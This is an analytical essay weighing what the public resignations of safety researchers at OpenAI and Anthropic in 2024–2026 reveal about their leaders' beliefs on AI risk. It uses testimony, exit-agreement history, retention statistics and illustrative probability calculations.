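The little public evidence there is makes the end of the superalignment team look more like a cut than a reorganization. The team was short of compute before it closed, and many of its researchers soon left, as did the man who took over its work. The 2026 changes are harder to classify, because the preparedness staff apparently stayed and outside access grew. Even proof of a cut would mainly be evidence against the explanation that leaders had changed their minds about how to do safety work, and it wouldn't show whether Altman feared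 AI less.

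## What reasons have departing safety staff given?

Outsiders rely on departing researchers to explain why they left. Some of the people who left OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 had watched their leaders make decisions, so they could judge whether those leaders seemed to fear AI. The best-known departing staff mostly complained that their company put something else ahead of safety. None of them plainly accused a chief executive of believing the danger wasn't real.

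### OpenAI, April to October 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024, a month before Leike and Sutskever. He thought the company was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for the consequences. In an interview reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that people who worked on AGI safety had less and less influence at the company. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks, because the communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what OpenAI published.

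Kokotajlo had stopped trusting the company too. He had begun to think about leaving before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sealed the deal". He recalled that the plan in 2022 was to get AI companies to promise how they would react when their models became dangerous, and then to use those promises as a template for laws. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's objections did not seem to be in good faith.

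He said it felt as if Altman and Brockman were "consolidating power", but that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He also gave an explanation that could hold even if people at the company believed in the risks and acted in good faith. Incentives and majority opinion influence which views seem reasonable inside a company, he argued, so its staff naturally conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

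Leike had seen much more, having run the superalignment team, helped write its pledge of compute and reportedly argued with Murati about the shortfall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*, he said in his resignation posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time before reaching a "breaking point". He had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world to study how to control a superintelligence. By the time he left, he thought it should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

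Leike wrote that "we are long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". He may have meant that OpenAI's leaders doubted the danger, but it is more likely he meant that they accepted it and were busy with something else, because his other complaints were about priorities, compute and "shiny products". Leike, who went on to join Anthropic, had ample opportunity to learn what Murati and Altman thought of the danger, and he didn't say that they thought it small. Altman conceded that there was a lot more to do.

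Sutskever gave his reason much later, testifying that he had left to pursue a new vision at his own company. Schulman, who took over alignment research after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Meyer writes that Sutskever and Schulman, both OpenAI cofounders, wanted to focus more on safe AI. In his farewell post on X, Schulman called his decision to leave personal and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research.

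Schulman led the work and could see what resources it got, so his post is the best testimony in the leaders' favor from that year. But farewell posts are usually polite, and he was leaving to do similar research at a competitor.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, mainly because he wanted independence. He complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He also thought his warnings would be more effective from a nonprofit, because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He hesitated to accept the support OpenAI offered for his outside research, in case it reduced his independence or appeared to.

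Kokotajlo and Brundage both objected to controls on publishing. Meyer adds that Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. We can't infer much from these controls about what Altman believed, because an executive who thought AI was harmless would find such papers needlessly alarming, and one who thought it was deadly might still worry about their effect on customers and regulators.

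Brundage showed Altman a draft of his announcement and still encouraged people to work at OpenAI. He said that AI companies in general don't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves. In his account, they are tempted to cut corners because their interests don't always match society's and because they can't easily prove to others that they are being careful. If he is right, an executive could fear AI from the beginning and still neglect safety, without any change in his beliefs or priorities.

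Meyer suspects a more personal motive. OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job and was handing his economic researchers to its new chief economist. Meyer suggests this may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage didn't describe it as a grievance in his announcement and did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers his departure and those from OpenAI in the same week. Sharma had joined Anthropic in 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the team was created in early 2025. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore), he had studied why AI models flatter their users, developed defenses against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments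 that a system is safe enough to use.

Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes this sentence and his claim that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. Semafor takes him to mean pressure on the safety team specifically, which would be a more serious charge. Neither passage names an executive or a decision.

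His complaint only makes sense if he thought his colleagues had the right values. He was accusing them, and perhaps himself, of failing to act on their beliefs, a charge close to one of misplaced priorities. He said that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI and bioweapons were two. Amodei, his chief executive, had just said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast and that regulation should force the industry's leaders to slow down.

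### Coxon's two explanations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului”*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that he had moved to Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety.

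In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers used moderate language with the press but told him in private that they were afraid. Sceptics such as Sacks suspect that executives instead exaggerate their fears in public.

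Coxon then raised the sceptics' main objection, that people who believed this wouldn't keep building AI. He answered that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes well but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

If he is right, an observer can't infer from the race what either company's staff believe, because the companies are doing much the same thing even though many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed the danger and people at Anthropic have. The remedies would also differ. Better evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI, but people at Anthropic already accept the danger and would need a reason to trust their competitors.

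His remark about OpenAI is easy to exaggerate, because he wrote about "many" people there and did not mention Altman or any other leader. He also didn't say which company's executives had told him about their fears. Someone can believe in a danger without having internalized it, like a driver who knows the figures for road deaths and doesn't wear a seat belt. None of the five explanations quite covers such a person, who would give the same survey answers as someone terrified but would not act afraid.

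In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but never called it fake. He also didn't think private companies should be making this decision alone.

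He said he was leaving the industry. By his own account, he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. However, he still owned equity in OpenAI. He pledged in November to donate his equity, Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

Critics object that he barely knew Anthropic, and some say he was there for only six weeks. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), adds that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. He evidently planned the publicity, but that doesn't make what he said false. His short stay is a better reason for doubt, since he can't have seen many of Anthropic's major decisions. He was at OpenAI for much longer.

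Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. All three made much the same argument, and Lichtenberg warns that a claim can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. We should therefore ignore the size of Coxon's audience and look at who confirmed what he wrote.

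### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

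Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from current models was low, a qualification included in Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos”*. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than people at Anthropic had expected. His 10% is therefore mostly a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so he could keep working on today's models without contradicting himself.

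Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

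If Marks is right about seniority, the executives who set Anthropic's budgets are also the people there most worried about AI risk. If the company's safety team were underfunded, executive complacency would not explain it.

But Marks gave no figures, and he presumably knows Anthropic's managers far better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety, so it would be odd if they worried less than recent recruits. At a company with different founders, senior staff might worry less than junior staff. Senior people may also talk about the danger more because doing so is part of their job. An anonymous survey that recorded each person's rank could test the claim at several companies.

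Hubinger's figure is less unusual than it may seem. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Other serious researchers put the chance far lower, some near zero.

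Marketing is a poor explanation for Hubinger's admission that his employer, Anthropic, has no plan to control the technology and isn't clearly on track to find one, because that would be unlikely to reassure investors. Marketing could explain why an employee would talk about extinction, since Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares and a product that could end the world sounds powerful.

The three replies are not independent evidence, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company, responded to the same posts within about two days and could read one another's answers. They also confirmed only part of Coxon's account. They agreed with Coxon about what AI developers believe, but Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts, and none of their quoted statements repeats the charge that the company is acting irresponsibly.

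Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, according to paddo. Amodei went much further on 13 September, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe calls for a slowdown from the chief executives of several AI companies around the same time.

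paddo is unimpressed by Amodei's reply, which "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting it. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. That is a fair reading of what they wrote, though Amodei's words alone can't show that he was sincere. Either way, Coxon and Amodei explain Anthropic's conduct in the same way, and Coxon thinks the explanation is a reason to stop.

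### Robinson and the culture of fixing things later

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He therefore knew a lot about what OpenAI tested before each launch and how much time it allowed. His essay is about the whole company, and the published extracts don't describe what any particular executive told him.

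Robinson thought it had become too dangerous to release AI systems and strengthen their safeguards as problems appear, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. There, engineers have to show that a design is safe before anyone switches it on, because they may not get a chance to fix it afterwards.

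He also asked AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields. He wrote that before building much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mint quotes his view that OpenAI's approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence find it hard to be humble.

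This comes closer than anything the earlier leavers said to accusing OpenAI's leaders of not believing in the risk. An executive who is sure that his engineers will fix every problem in time doesn't expect a catastrophe, even if he would agree in an interview that AI is dangerous. In the budget model, he would have a low p. However, Robinson presents this optimism as a habit of successful people in Silicon Valley and doesn't suggest that anyone had changed their mind. The leaders might already have been this optimistic when OpenAI gave the superalignment team its four-year deadline.

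OpenAI told Mint that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training. That answers part of Robinson's complaint, since it is better to catch a problem in training than after release, but he would presumably reply that OpenAI is still waiting for the problem to appear.

### A former Anthropic manager in November

Zarkesh, who published his letter on 26 November 2026, wasn't on a safety team either. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He quit partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

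He says Anthropic kept loosening its own limits. At first it wasn't sure it should do research on making AI more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually many people there came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He grew disturbed by how good a reason Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind.

Zarkesh is confident that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world". But he thinks Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that it can't trust its competitors, which gives it an incentive to think badly of them. If Amodei came to think better of OpenAI, he would find it harder to defend his own company's pace on safety grounds.

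A leader could have an honest belief about AI but a distorted one about his rivals. The case for building a technology he fears depends on how careless those rivals are, so if he overestimates their carelessness, he will race when he shouldn't. An observer who looked only at his conduct might blame his view of AI when he had actually misjudged a rival such as Altman.

Zarkesh says he made this mistake himself. Later in the letter, which IT之家 reports in Chinese, he recalls being frightened of OpenAI because he thought it acted rashly and didn't take some of AI's risks seriously enough. After leaving Anthropic and talking to hundreds of people in and around the industry, he decided he had been too prejudiced against Altman. He now wants Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more. His change of mind is a reason for caution about what people at Anthropic, including those who came from OpenAI,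 say OpenAI's leaders believe.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson resigned. Mint mentions the dismissals in a single line and gives the reason as policy violations involving sensitive information. That is consistent with the accusation, reported by Kommersant, that the researchers had leaked to an AI safety organization. Mint includes no response from the researchers to compare with OpenAI's version.

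These three researchers lost their jobs, so they haven't given a reason for leaving and belong in a separate category from Robinson and Leike. If OpenAI's accusation is correct, they may have thought outsiders needed to know about a danger, or they may have had some other motive. Even the first motive would be evidence of their own fears, not Altman's. An executive who fears a catastrophe has as much reason to protect his company's secrets as one who doesn't, and perhaps more if the secrets could help someone build or steal a dangerous model.

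### Do leavers accuse their leaders of disbelief?

The table groups the nine people who resigned by their reasons for leaving. The middle column lists those who stated a reason plainly, and the right-hand column lists those whose words could fairly be read as giving that reason. One person can appear in several rows.

| Reason | Gave it plainly | Arguably gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders don't believe in the danger | Nobody | Leike, Coxon, Robinson |
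| Misplaced priorities | Kokotajlo, Leike, Coxon, Zarkesh | Brundage, Sharma, Robinson |
| Loss of trust in leaders | Kokotajlo | Coxon |
| Culture or competence | Leike, Robinson | Kokotajlo, Sharma, Zarkesh |
| Independence | Brundage | Kokotajlo |
| Personal | Sutskever, Schulman | Nobody |

Four people clearly complained about priorities, and none clearly complained about leaders' disbelief in the risk. Including doubtful cases, the counts are seven for priorities and three for disbelief. Two of the four, Coxon and Zarkesh, didn't work on safety. Among the seven people who did, only Kokotajlo and Leike clearly complained about priorities, and the counts including doubtful cases are five for priorities and two for disbelief.

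Departing staff would probably talk more about priorities even if their leaders privately thought the danger was imaginary. Researchers can see a refused request for chips or a launch date that leaves no time for testing, but not how likely an executive thinks extinction is. Accusing a former boss of lying about extinction is also a serious step. The absence of such accusations is therefore weaker evidence that leaders believe in the danger than it appears from the table.

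A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a departing employee has a 20% chance of accusing leaders of disbelief if the leaders don't believe in the danger, and a 5% chance if they do. Six of the nine worked on safety at OpenAI. If each decided independently, the chance that none of the six would make the accusation is about 2.8 times as high if the leaders believe in the danger. If none did, an observer who began at 50% would become 74% confident that the leaders believe in it. But if one phrase in Robinson's essay, "unimpeded optimism", counts as an accusation, the observer's confidence falls to 37%.

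Departing staff have less reason to volunteer favorable remarks about their leaders than criticism, so the favorable remarks are more informative. Coxon and Zarkesh, who left Anthropic, both thought the company was making a terrible mistake, but said that the people making it understood the danger. Hubinger and Marks, who still work there, agree that the company's leaders fear it.

The testimony about OpenAI's leaders is less informative. Brundage said they would accept that they weren't ready for AGI, and Schulman said they supported alignment research, but both men were leaving on good terms. Kokotajlo, who left on worse terms, said he couldn't see how the leaders made their decisions. Leike could see more, but in his resignation posts he wrote about what the leaders had prioritized and didn't say whether Altman was afraid.

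## How much weight can a resignation bear?

When a safety researcher resigns in protest, we can usually conclude that the researcher is worried, because few people give up a well-paid job over a fear they don't have. To draw conclusions about what the company's leaders believe, we have to rely on what the researcher says about them. For that, the researcher must be sincere and must also have been in a position to find out what the leaders believed.

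Kokotajlo risked a fortune to be able to criticize OpenAI, so it is hard to doubt his sincerity. But he told Goldman that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes. Suppose a former employee is 95% likely to be sincere but only 30% likely to have seen enough of Altman to judge his beliefs. If sincerity and access are unrelated, the chance that the employee has both is about 29%.

A former employee may also have good evidence about a leader's honesty. Todor Markov, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, told a court in 2025 that Altman was "a person of low integrity". According to Fortune (2025), Markov said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit practices. If that is true, we should be more doubtful of everything Altman says about AI risk, whether he sounds frightened or relaxed, but we still wouldn't know how worried he really is.

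### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing. Kelsey Piper of Vox, whose report Willison (2024) quotes, had seen the exit agreement. It forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

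A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to the Vox passage that Hasnain quotes. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* relays two cases in which the papers expired after only seven days. After one former employee declined to sign and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. Because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on any exchange, the new threat was nearly as serious. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

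Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and promised that OpenAI would never use it. Vox then published company documents that, Gizmodo reported, Altman and other senior executives had signed. One with Altman's signature was dated April 2023. Chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so his signature proves only that he could have known. Kwon admitted to staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

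On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to its former employees to release them from their non-disparagement clauses. It said it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for people whose clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticize them. Senior people are the most likely both to have negotiated such a clause and to know what Altman thought.

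Former employees who are free to criticize OpenAI may still have a duty of confidentiality, which is standard at many technology companies. That duty can stop them from repeating what an executive said in a meeting, so they may now be free to call OpenAI reckless but not to give the evidence.

We therefore can't treat the silence of people who left before May 2024 as a sign that they were satisfied. We also can't compare the amount of public criticism before and after that date and conclude that OpenAI got worse.

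### Who leaves, and who explains why

Even without such agreements, the public would hear from an unusual group of people. Those who worry most about AI risk tend to choose safety jobs. OpenAI's early employees often came from AI research or safety communities, while many newer ones had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, according to Fortune (2024). As the company hired more people with other concerns, its safety researchers could have become more isolated even if nobody, including Altman, had changed their mind.

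Employees who like their jobs rarely write publicly about why they stay. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that most OpenAI employees seemed content after Altman's return and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after.

An invented example shows how misleading the public record can be. Suppose 20 members of a 30-person safety team trust the company's leaders and 10 don't. Six of the doubters leave, and each has a one-in-two chance of publishing criticisms. Four of the others leave, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of publicly defending the company. On average, this produces three public criticisms and 0.2 defenses, although two-thirds of the team trusted the leaders. If an exit agreement cut each departing doubter's chance of speaking to one in twenty, the expected number of criticisms would fall from 3 to 0.3. Canceling the agreement would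 then increase criticism tenfold, even if the leaders' behavior hadn't changed.

Many leavers also join or start competitors. Leike, Schulman and Markov joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. They may have moved because they cared about safety, but they now benefit if people think OpenAI is careless. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that engineers in general were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. It suggested several reasons, including Anthropic's culture, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of its Claude models among engineers. It didn't mention safety, though career data can't show why anyone moved. A safety researcher's move to Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of alarm unless the researcher gives that reason.

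Staying doesn't prove that someone is content either. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality may leave first, which would deprive the organization of the best complaints.

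He also pointed out that leaving doesn't always let people escape the problem. Parents who move their children out of a bad public school still live in a community that the school helps to educate. Similarly, a catastrophe caused by OpenAI's models would kill researchers who had left the company too. Someone who is very frightened of AI may therefore stay, hoping to make it safer. Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, The Next Web reported, and kept his job at Anthropic.

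Coxon seems to have understood the value of speaking up. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he ended his posts by asking researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Threatening to leave can be more powerful than leaving or complaining. In November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and he did. If resignations count as votes against Altman, this threat was a much larger vote in his favor. But it wasn't a vote about AI risk, and employees with equity had a financial reason to want the crisis to end.

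### When leaving is expensive

A resignation is a credible signal only if the person gives up something that an insincere person would have kept. Many AI researchers can find another excellent job within days, so they may give up very little by leaving.

Kokotajlo risked far more money by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement than by resigning. The equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. He could have resigned, signed and kept it, as long as he never criticized the company. If he only wanted a better job or a quiet exit, he had no reason to refuse.

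By OpenAI's account he lost nothing, since the company said it hadn't canceled anyone's vested units. But he refused before it gave that assurance, so his choice should be judged by the loss he expected. Even if he thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was bluffing, he was accepting an average loss of more than 40% of his family's wealth. That is strong evidence that he cared about being free to speak. Fear of AI is the more natural explanation for his refusal, because he had resigned over doubts that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, though he might have refused on principle without being especially afraid. But his sacrifice didn't give him any better information about Altman.

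Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his stock would have vested, so he gave up the prospect of equity rather than equity he had already earned. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

The timing makes his decision look expensive. Two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares. If he had been planning to leave anyway and cared mainly about money, he would probably have waited. But Mills gives no value for the stock he lost, so we can't say how much he gave up. He also still had his OpenAI equity when he resigned, which would have made the loss easier to afford. The cost is good evidence that he badly wanted to leave, but we have to rely on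 what he said to learn why.

### Did half of OpenAI's safety staff leave?

Many departures might tell us more than any single one. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had started with about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, so about 14, or 47%, had left.

Kokotajlo is the only source for the count, and he had left four months earlier, though he still had friends at the company. Goldman names eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo himself makes 11, so most of the 14 people he counted can be identified. The starting figure of 30 is less certain because it depends on who counts as safety staff. The superalignment team still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May, after both its leaders had resigned, and other people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety too. Some of the team's members moved to other groups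 where they could do similar research.

SignalFire found that 67% of OpenAI's new employees were still there after two years. If people leave at a steady rate, that works out to about 12.5% leaving every eight months, so OpenAI should have lost about 4 of its 30 safety researchers between January and August 2024. It reportedly lost 14, more than three times as many.

| Assumption | Expected departures | Reported departures |
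|---|---|---|
| 30 staff who leave at the company's usual rate | 4 | 14 |
| Safety staff normally leave at twice that rate | 7 | 14 |
| OpenAI had 40 safety staff at the start | 5 | 14 |
| The departures took twelve months | 5 | 14 |
| Only the people named in the press left | 4 | 11 |

The gap remains after all these changes, but the 67% is a rough guide. SignalFire relied on what people wrote on LinkedIn and included every kind of employee. Its figure also covers the first two years in a job, when people may be more or less likely to leave than later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the Anthropic employees in the comparison joined between 2021 and early 2023. If SignalFire used the same dates for OpenAI, its "normal" rate already includes some departures from 2024. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows*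 (2025) adds that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to assess because the companies are so small and young.

Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for research and advanced engineering jobs for each one who left, while Anthropic hired 22. These newer data don't solve the problem, because the ratios mostly measure growth. A company that started the year with 1,000 people, lost 200 and hired 1,140 would have a ratio of 5.7, even though a fifth of its original staff might have left.

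### Why fourteen departures aren't fourteen votes

If each of the 30 researchers had an independent 12.5% chance of leaving, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 220,000. That low probability is not enough to conclude that something extraordinary had convinced the researchers, one after another, that OpenAI's leaders no longer cared about safety.

But their decisions weren't independent. Although Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", people can give up individually for the same reason.

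The researchers had plenty of shared reasons to leave. In the boardroom fight of November 2023, directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats and Sutskever lost his influence. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the superalignment team with enough political capital to get it compute. Then he and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told everyone else on the team that they would be moving to new jobs. By then, even a researcher with no opinion about Altman's beliefs had good reason to look elsewhere, and might have wanted to follow Leike to Anthropic.

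Allowing for a shared cause makes the departures much less surprising. Suppose an upheaval like this has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any eight-month period and would raise each researcher's chance of leaving to 45%. Then the chance of losing at least 14 people is about 1 in 40. These numbers are invented, but almost any realistic allowance for upheavals makes the figure of 1 in 220,000 meaningless.

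Ignoring the shared cause also makes the departures look like much stronger evidence about the leaders' beliefs than they are. Suppose a resignation is 1.5 times as likely if the leaders have stopped worrying about catastrophe as if they haven't. An observer who started out 50% sure that they had stopped worrying, and who treated 14 resignations as independent, would become 99.7% sure. If all 14 people were reacting to one upheaval, which was itself 1.5 times as likely under leaders who had stopped worrying, the observer should be only 60% sure. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since some of the 14 may have learned things that the others didn't know.

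### What happens after company directors resign

Too few people have resigned from AI safety teams for anyone to check how often such resignations predict trouble. Company directors resign much more often. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) examines 7,154 departures of independent directors who had served at American companies between 1999 and 2010. Independent directors sit on a company's board but don't work for it.

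Most directors leave for ordinary reasons, mainly retirement. To set those cases aside, the three economists estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, attendance, other jobs and the company's recent performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director had more than a 75% chance of staying. About 30% of the departures were surprises. Comparing 4 expected departures with 14 at OpenAI is a crude version of the same method.

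Companies did worse in the year after a surprise departure. Their chance of having to correct their published accounts because of irregularities rose by 0.4 percentage points from a normal 1.57%, and their chance of facing a lawsuit alleging securities fraud rose by 0.9 points from a normal 3.78%. Both are increases of about a quarter. Investors also reacted less favorably to their takeovers. None of these problems became more likely after expected departures.

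Losing a good director might itself have caused the trouble. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who had died in office, whose departures had nothing to do with expected trouble. Companies had no more trouble than usual after these deaths. The economists concluded that directors who resign unexpectedly often see trouble coming and leave to protect their reputations. They also cite research finding that directors generally don't give the true reason for leaving.

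This gives some support to the idea that insiders know something, but the effect is small. Roughly 98% of companies didn't have to make such a correction in the year after a surprise departure. If a safety researcher's resignation were equally informative about the leaders' beliefs, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, it would raise an observer's estimate from 50% to only 56%.

A safety researcher's resignation could be more informative than a director's, because researchers often explain themselves in public and some give up a lot of money. It could also be less informative. False accounts eventually come to light, so economists can check whether the directors who left were right to worry, but nobody can check in the same way whether a departing researcher was right about what Altman believed.

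Departures may also have done more harm at OpenAI than at these companies. The directors' deaths did no measurable harm, but if Kahn's sources are right, losing Sutskever made it harder for the superalignment team to get compute. Some of the neglect that people later blamed on OpenAI's leaders could therefore have resulted from his departure.

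## Does the inference hold at Anthropic, and for the training pauses of 2026?

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI, and most of it shows neglect of safety. If neglecting safety shows that leaders don't fear AI, then leaders who do fear it should run their companies differently. Anthropic is a good test of this, because Amodei often warns of catastrophe and several people who have worked for him say he means it. In 2026 both companies also paused some of their training for safety. By the same reasoning, those pauses should count as evidence that their leaders do fear AI, since pausing training is a sacrifice.

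### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risk. Anthropic had to have specified safeguards ready if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

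Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a TIME report, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Unlike with OpenAI's refusals of compute, we therefore know who made the decision.

Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now recommends many of the stronger protections to the whole industry instead of promising them itself. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company will adopt stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals that it will grade itself on.

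Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on uncertain science, slow governments and the difficulty of acting alone. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

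The company also argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

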